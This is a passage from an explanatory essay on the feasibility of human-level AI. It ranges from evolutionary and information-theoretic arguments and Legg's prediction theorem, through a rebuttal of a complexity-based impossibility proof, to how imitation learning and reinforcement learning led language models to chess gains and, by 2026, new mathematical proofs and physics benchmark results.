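Moravec argued in 1976 that the existence of intelligent animals should encourage engineers, much as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

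Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, the fact that a blind process produced intelligence suggests that workable designs are not terribly rare, so clever engineers should be able to find one somehow. In the second, engineers would rerun evolution itself on fast computers. Both versions are about the difficulty of *finding* a design, and the second also gives a figure for the computation the search would need.

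Engineers have some advantages over natural selection. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things people achieved and evolution did not. Evolution tries random changes close to what already exists, while people can plan and use theory. He therefore treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper bound on the difficulty of engineering it. But an upper bound is useful only if it is fairly low, so the argument must also assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

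### The observation selection effect

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does little to support that premise, because people could not have found anything else. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, every civilisation that asks how hard it is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers exist.

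Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The presence of human intelligence is not the same kind of evidence, because a species has to be intelligent to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve.

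How much this damages the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You wake up and find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers of some suitable kind. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes the probability of heads 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier before you see your room number, and learning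 that you are in the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

Under the first rule alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If we add the second rule, the same fact makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely that evolving intelligence is easy than that it is hard. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts the second rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. The second rule also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided there was any chance of that to begin with. Some philosophers accept these consequences. But a rule that can outweigh any possible fossil evidence is a weak basis for a forecast about engineering, so it makes sense to see what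 we can learn from the biological evidence without it.

### Separately evolved clever animals

The most useful evidence comes from animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be roughly as clever as the non-human great apes.

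People could have existed without clever octopuses, so the selection effect does not explain why they exist. Evolution seems to have gone from something like a flatworm to complex learning and tool use several times, so getting that far probably did not require extraordinary luck.

The luck could still have come earlier. Shulman and Bostrom note that all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and a feature that evolved only once may have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. They compare this to eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but always use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature of early nerve cells may have made intelligence possible. The luck could also have come later, since an octopus's brain may be a dead end, as a chess program is for anyone who wants a program that can do everything.

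No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to get there may stop others from following, as humans perhaps did when they replaced the Neanderthals. If that usually happens, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from when humans appeared. The Earth was then about 5 billion years old, and the sun's stable life is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the life of a star. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we would expect to live on a much younger planet. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce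 it late in their star's life. Carter thought it would be too much of a coincidence for the typical time to be about equal to a star's life, so he concluded that intelligence is rare.

He supposed that evolution had to get through one or more "hard steps", each essential and each unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps in order within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. So among planets that complete them before their habitable time *T* runs out, the fraction that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

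Later estimates put the Earth's habitable period at about 5.5 billion years, with only about 1.1 billion remaining, so humans arrived after 80% of it had passed. If evolving intelligence takes one hard step, 80% of the planets where it evolves would get there at least as early as ours. With seven steps the share is 0.8⁷, or 21%, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. The shorter habitable period makes more steps plausible than Carter first thought, and he raised his own count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

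The dates are therefore evidence against a long series of lucky accidents, but we can't infer from them how unlikely each accident was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we look only at burglars who succeed, a lock that would take a million years on average will have taken about a quarter of an hour, much like one that would take ten hours on average. In the same way, the Earth's history is consistent with a single step that had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

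The implications for AI depend on which steps in evolution were hard. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, they are no obstacle to a programmer, who needs neither.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.8 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The hard-steps model predicts this even spacing. But the main reason for thinking each step improbable is that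 it seems to have happened only once, and they give two other explanations for that.

An evolutionary step may seem to have happened only once because the evidence of other occurrences has disappeared. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into permanent organs of photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago, in the lineage that led to plants. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly not know that it had happened twice.

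The other explanation is that the first lineage to succeed prevented others from doing so, either by taking up all the room or by changing the planet. Photosynthesis, for example, added oxygen to the air, which ended the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans appeared so late. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed an easy process for so long, but geologists can suggest several possible causes.

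They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and parts of their case are conjecture, since nobody knows how many lineages of complex cells have died out without leaving a trace. But they show that a step's late arrival is weak evidence that it was improbable. If they are right, much of evolution's four billion years was spent waiting for oxygen, a delay that engineers do not face.

### The computation needed to rerun evolution

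The other version of the evolutionary argument requires an estimate of the computation needed to simulate evolution. Shulman and Bostrom count only the period since nervous systems appeared, which they put at a billion years, and only the work done by nerve cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times their natural speed.

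The computation required then depends on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and speed is measured in FLOPS, or operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the speeds convert into totals as follows.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed for a one-year rerun, in FLOPS | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
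| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron in many separate parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, but the lower end calculated from their own inputs is 10³⁴, so they seem to have dropped a factor of a thousand. This makes little difference to their conclusion that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap from the fastest supercomputer of the time, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

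Training runs for AI models are now far larger than anything in 2012, but still tiny compared with a rerun of evolution. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known run as of mid-2026 was for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The least demanding rerun of evolution in the table would take about 600 trillion times as much. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, and Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, warns that estimates for undisclosed models are uncertain. Even so, nobody can have come close. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's every month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that rerun of evolution would take about six trillion times as much computation as the site could do in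 a year.

Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the rerun that needs the least computation would become possible in about 21 years, and the one that needs the most in about 36. But much of the growth has come from increased spending, which can't keep rising that fast for decades.

The figures are best read as estimates of the computation needed to produce intelligence in a very wasteful way. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it often selected against bigger brains because they use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom say no one knows whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or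 10²⁵. On the other hand, they left out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which evolution didn't have to simulate. They acknowledged that an estimate this uncertain can't support a forecast.

Progress since then suggests that building intelligence takes far less computation than rerunning evolution. Models trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP can write working software and hold a conversation on almost any subject. That is less than a trillionth of the computation in the lowest estimate for rerunning evolution. But these models learned from text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved, so part of the work of producing intelligence had already been done.

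### How much information the genome holds

A very long search can still have a short result. The physicist Michael Nielsen estimated how short that result might be in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. His figures measure difficulty by the length of the result.

Building a brain looks hard if we count its parts. The brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. If each connection takes ten numbers to describe, a full description of the wiring would take about 70 quadrillion bits (7 × 10¹⁶).

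The instructions for growing a brain are much shorter than a description of its wiring. DNA is a string of chemical letters of four kinds, so each letter carries two bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion letters, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits. At Shannon's rate of one bit per character of English, this is equivalent to 125 million characters or 25 million words, about thirty times the length of the King James Bible. The description of the wiring is about half a billion times longer. The genome is therefore too short to list the brain's connections and can only specify a general plan and some rules by which they form.

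The assumption of one half is arbitrary, and many of the differences probably have no effect. A more serious objection is that people may share most of what makes them intelligent with chimpanzees. Nielsen concedes that this is possible, though he guesses otherwise. His conclusion would hold even if he were wrong, because the entire human genome contains only about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is less than a ten-millionth of the information in the wiring. It is also only six times the storage that Turing thought a machine would need to play his game.

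These numbers measure only the plan for a newborn's brain. They exclude the living cell needed to carry out the genome's instructions and the years of experience the child then needs. So the estimate applies to Turing's child machine before its education. An adult's knowledge takes more space to store than the plan does, but nobody has to design that knowledge.

A short description can still be hard to find. There are 2 to the power 125 million strings of that length, a number with about 38 million digits, and nearly all of them would be useless. Evolution found a good one because it could get there by small improvements. We can't infer from the genome's length how long that should take.

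### One principle or many

Twenty-five million words could describe one deep principle with a great deal of fine tuning, or hundreds of unrelated mechanisms. In Minsky's "Society of Mind" theory, intelligence comes from many simple processes that differ greatly from one another. He wrote that the trick that makes us intelligent "is that there is no trick." As evidence, he pointed to the hundreds of regions in the brain, many with their own structure and role in mental life. Anthropologists and psychologists have also found complex behaviours in every known culture, including music, dance and the use of pronouns, which suggests that people inherit some quite specific machinery.

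Nielsen replies that different structures can come from common principles, as the different motions of comets, planets and the moon all come from gravity. His best evidence is an experiment, reported in 2000, in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area then developed a map of cells tuned to different directions, like the one normally found in the area for vision but less tidy. The ferrets also learned to use the rewired area to respond to flashes of light. This suggests that at least two parts of the brain learn in much the same way, although the tests of the ferrets' sight were crude.

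The genome figures can't settle the dispute. If the brain has 500 distinct mechanisms, 25 million words allow 50,000 for each, about the length of a technical manual. But the figures do rule out a version of Minsky's view in which there are too many mechanisms for any group of people to write down. The staff of Cyc may have been trying to write down the wrong thing, since most of what they entered was knowledge that a child learns and that no genome contains.

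Nielsen did not expect anyone to find a very short program for intelligence, say under a thousand lines, though he thought researchers should work as if one existed. The code that trains a language model is short, but it needs a large amount of text, so whether he was correct now depends on whether that text counts as part of the program.

### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Mathematicians can study how long a program must be without reference to brains. Many researchers regard prediction as central to intelligence, and Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program can learn to predict every reasonably simple pattern.

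Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and predicts the next digit. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, after some point, all its predictions are correct. Legg allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

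Any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The bound may be off by a fixed number of bits, whatever the value of *n*. The proof of this theorem takes only a few lines.

For any predictor, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s on which every guess is wrong. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the digits before it. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could continue.

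The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the defeating sequence must have a complexity greater than *n*, because the predictor cannot learn it. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least about *n*.

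Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs stop producing digits, so to avoid waiting for them indefinitely, the predictor stores the number of programs that never stop. For sequences generated by programs of up to a million bits, it needs about a million bits, plus roughly forty more and a fixed constant.

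This construction makes the theorem less discouraging than it first appears. The method takes a paragraph to describe, and nearly all of the predictor's length is in the stored number. The predictor is "complex" in the sense that it contains a lot of information, but it can still work on one simple principle. However, no general method can calculate the number, so a predictor of this kind may exist without anyone being able to find it. Legg also showed that, beyond a certain level of power, a given set of mathematical axioms cannot be used to prove that any particular predictor is that powerful.

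The theorem also requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those designed to defeat the predictor. A simple program can still learn some complex sequences. A million random digits repeated forever form an extremely complex sequence, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. The world people live in is full of regularities and was not designed to defeat their predictions. Legg's result rules out a short program that can learn everything, but not one that can learn most of what matters to us.

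### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that producing human-like intelligence by learning from human behaviour would take an infeasible amount of computation. It concludes that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. For an input of size 100, *n*³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ, a combinatorial explosion, is about 10³⁰.

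They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A situation is a string of *n* binary digits, a behaviour is another string, and for each situation some behaviours count as human-like. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution, *D*, which sets how likely each pair is. The task is to find a program of at most *K* bits that picks a human-like behaviour more often than random choice would. The program's advantage over chance and the method's probability of finding such a program can both be very small, as long as neither shrinks faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. They call this task AI-by-Learning and assume that a suitable program exists.

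The proof links the task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example is a string of *n* digits with an answer of 0 or 1. The problem is to decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

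Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. They could repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect program existed, the best one found would almost certainly do better than chance, and if none existed, it could not. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That is supposed to be impossible, so no such method can exist.

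van Rooij and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on the real difficulty, because actual engineers have messy data and want far more than a slight advantage over chance. They infer that existing systems must be wrong "in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look, and that anyone who finds them human-like has not tested them hard enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance therefore need not resemble human behaviour, and a method that learned human behaviour perfectly might still fail on them. If it fails, the proof does not reach a contradiction.

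He shows how serious the problem is by applying the same proof to other tasks. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to people, so it would equally "prove" that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey. The theorem actually establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. Like Legg's theorem, it depends on requiring a single method to succeed in every case.

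A defender might say that human behaviour comes close to including every pattern, because people can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, including cryptographic scrambling procedures designed to produce unpredictable results. Guerzhoy answers that nobody has shown this to be enough. The procedure may be easy to learn if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody can predict the result, including another human being.

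There is another reason to doubt that a proof of this type could work for one fixed target. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves in a sufficiently human-like way. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would complete Ingenia's task at once. Nobody knows how to write such a method because that requires finding the program, and a theorem about running time does not measure how hard that is.

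Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour *is* learnable. Every practical learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for most arbitrary data. A method for learning human behaviour would need a bias suited to that behaviour. No theorem guarantees or rules out that engineers will find one, so the only way to know is to train systems and see what they can do.

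## How learning to imitate human text led to problem-solving

Language models are the largest test so far of whether engineers can find a suitable bias. In the first stage of training, they learn only to guess the next word in text that people have written. By late 2026, models that had started this way were proving theorems that no person had managed to prove. Only some of what happened in between counts as imitation.

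### What the prediction loss rewards

The first stage of training lowers a single number, the average penalty per word, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

N is the number of words in the text, wₜ is the word at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that word after reading all the words before it. The sum covers all N positions. The formula has no term for truth, arithmetic or reasoning, but some words are very hard to predict without them.

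Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The boxes weigh 17, 26 and 38 kilograms, so together they weigh 81." If a model divides its probability evenly among the numbers it can't rule out, its penalty for the 81 is the base-2 logarithm of how many such numbers there are.

| What the model can work out | Numbers left | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has two digits | 90 | 6.5 |
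| It lies between 70 and 89 | 20 | 4.3 |
| It ends in 1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| It lies between 70 and 89 and ends in 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It is 81 | 1 | 0 |

Estimating the size of the total and adding the right-hand digits are both parts of addition. Each lowers the penalty without the other, so training can approach addition in small steps instead of having to find the whole method at once.

A model could also lower the penalty by memorising the sentence. But there are 729,000 possible lists of three two-digit numbers and about 66 million of four, and most of them never appear in the text. As with Levesque's two books, a method for adding takes up much less room than a table of answers, and it also works for sums that the table lacks. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, which had no special training in arithmetic, and it got about 80% of sums of two three-digit numbers right. When the researchers searched the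 training text for 2,000 of the test sums, they found only 17, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But it got only about 9% of sums with five-digit numbers right, so it had not fully learned the method children learn at school.

Sums are rare in ordinary text. If one like this turned up once in every million words, learning to add would lower the average penalty by only 0.0000065 bits per word. Learning spelling, grammar and topic lowers it far more, so a model learns those first. Rarer skills tend to appear only in larger models that train on more text.

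Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that "next-token predictor" describes the task a model is trained on but not how the model does it. He adds that people are predictors in the same sense, because the brain predicts its next sensory input, and nobody concludes that people can do nothing else. The comparison rebuts the argument that a model trained to predict text can only predict text, but it is not evidence that models have other abilities.

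### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text isn't necessarily limited to human intelligence. He points out that predicting a particular text is a different task from producing one like it, and often a harder one.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer of such a page might pick 1,009 and 2,003, multiply them, and type "2,021,027, 1,009, 2,003". A model has to predict 1,009 after seeing only the product. If it tried the primes in order, it would have to test 169 of them to find one that divides the product. A computer can multiply even two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no published method can recover them from their product in any practical time.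 The formula still penalises the model for failing to predict them.

Most text is less extreme, but writers often have advantages that the predictor lacks. A scientist writing up an experiment copies the results from the instruments, while a model has to infer them from the description of the method. An author can spend a day on a paragraph that the model must predict immediately. Human errors can also be hard to predict. To predict that a particular student will get a sum wrong by forgetting to carry, a model needs to know both how to add and how that student adds. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a character well enough to guess which mistakes the character would make, and who performs them without being as error-prone herself.

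Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human", which drew the most criticism. In the replies to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter called the comparison a confusion. The commenter argued that brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input, and that predicting the activity of every retinal cell perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. People and models both fall far short of doing their tasks perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the idea that a system trained on human text cannot learn abilities that humans lack.

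He was right on that narrower point. The loss still falls when a model improves beyond human ability, so the training task sets no ceiling there. But another commenter objected that there was no reason to think real networks could ever predict that well, given realistic limits on their size and training text. The prime numbers illustrate this too, because a model that can't factor large numbers will continue to have a higher loss. Only experiments can show how far any model gets.

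A third commenter thought "imitator" was still the more useful word in practice. Someone who thinks of a model as an imitator will expect it to fail when asked to program an unusual variation on a known algorithm, because the web contains nothing quite like it. That was a sensible rule of thumb in April 2023, but it would have predicted the results of 2026 poorly.

### Chess models that outplayed their examples

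Chess is a good test of whether an imitator can surpass what it imitates, because ratings measure players' strength precisely. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games drawn from about a billion that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game, character by character, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

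Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93%, so the first model would have easily beaten the best players it was trained on. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass the players it was trained on.

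The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts a person would. A lower temperature T favours the moves that were already most likely, typically by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six bad ones. A model that imitates them faithfully also plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the share rises to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. At 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, the model plays the best move almost every time. Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the players. Weak players make different mistakes, so the best move gets more votes than any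 single bad one.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a model needs a low temperature to outperform its best teacher. At temperature 1, the model's results are an average of its teachers' results, and an average can't exceed the best of them. In the chess games, lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per position, and by more than five in some. This fits the idea that weak players lose because they make a few serious blunders among many reasonable moves.

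Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most voters make. If 50% of players fell into a trap and 40% saw it, a model at low temperature would fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed for a similar reason. Players rated up to 1,500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out.

Averaging also isn't enough by itself, because after about fifteen moves nearly every game reaches a position that has never occurred before, which leaves no past moves to average. The model has to generalize from old positions that are similar in ways that matter for the game. Its internal values did group positions partly by who was winning, although nobody had trained it to judge that.

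Zhang and colleagues say they found only the removal of errors, not novel abstract reasoning. Their experiment shows that an imitator can outdo its examples, but it doesn't explain how a model could find something that none of its examples contained.

### What reward adds when a program can check the answer

Long solutions are also hard for a system that has learned only from text. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky describes an argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it writes at length, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. The commenter had seen ChatGPT write in a chess commentary that a queen had been captured when it had not, and then base its later moves on that error. If one step in a thousand goes wrong and nothing later repairs it, a solution of 5,000 steps has less than a 1% chance of being right.

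This argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing repairs the mistake. People often make mistakes when they work on a long problem, but they check their work and go back. Published text contains few examples of this, because authors usually delete their false starts. A model can also learn the habit through reinforcement learning.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers train "reasoning models", which write out a long train of thought before they answer. Often the model first learns to imitate people's step-by-step solutions to problems. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from software that checks the answer, which is more reliable than a score based on people's preferences. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

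In a typical version, the model writes many solutions to the same problem. Those in which it checks a result or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, so training makes these habits more common, even if nobody has supplied examples of them.

Writing out the steps itself helps a language model solve problems. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, so writing a thousand words of working before answering gives it a thousand times as much computation as answering at once, and each word can build on the ones before it. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 proof that models of the usual design can solve a strictly wider class of problems when they are allowed to write intermediate steps.

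In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported taking a model that had only learned to predict text and, without showing it worked solutions, rewarding it for correct answers in a prescribed format. The model's success rate on a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Majority voting again helped, raising the rate to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

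Rewards could not have taught a model to solve problems from scratch. A program that typed random characters would never produce a correct proof, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. This is Turing's objection to teaching by reward alone. Learning to imitate human text overcomes it by bringing a model close enough to a solution that it sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, and training can build on that success.

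Researchers disagree about how much "the rest" amounts to. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that a model trained only on text, if given several hundred attempts at each problem, solves at least as many problems as the same model does after reinforcement learning. They argued that the reward made existing abilities more reliable but added no new ones. That may be true of the fairly short training they studied. But even if it were true in general, reliability is a large part of solving hard problems. If a proof has fifty difficult steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, compared with three times in five if it got each step right 99% of the time.

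Kempt and Lavie conclude that imitating reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning. They think the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021, suited earlier models but is no longer useful. They still consider the newer models brittle and lacking in common sense. Their main conclusion is easy to accept if intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. Levesque made much the same point about a person who adds by following a short book of instructions.

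### New proofs and calculations in 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are much less focused at a typical moment than when the focus is sharpest. It implies two other famous conjectures, including Kakeya's, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

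*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that mathematicians proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension and depends on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The company obtained the proof on 18 October and the next day had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The model could not have copied this proof from past text, because nobody had found one. It also could not have succeeded by writing something that merely looked like a proof, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The model did have the earlier partial proofs and a huge literature to draw on, and a critic could say that it recombined other people's ideas. Human mathematicians do that too, and they had not found the combination that works in 35 years.

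This success was one of many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had not solved. It made no reported progress on about nine in ten of them, but it produced results on 372, fully solving 63% of these and solving special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

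*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Many were variations on published calculations, changed enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The models got no hints, but they could search the web and write programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and three other models got between 21 and 34.

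One problem about black holes shows the difference between copying a solution and solving the problem. A published paper contained the calculation for five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem was set in four dimensions. Two of the weaker models found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, which gave the wrong answer. A solver had to adapt the equations, handle points where they break down, and write a program to solve them numerically. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

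Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. So the models relied on past text for the physics they used in their solutions. But as far as Chandra and colleagues know, none of the answers was public at the time. Some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, though, so they can't rule out that an answer leaked.

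Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be correct. Leaks would not explain this, because a model that had copied the experts' answers would have repeated their errors.

### A short program and an expensive education

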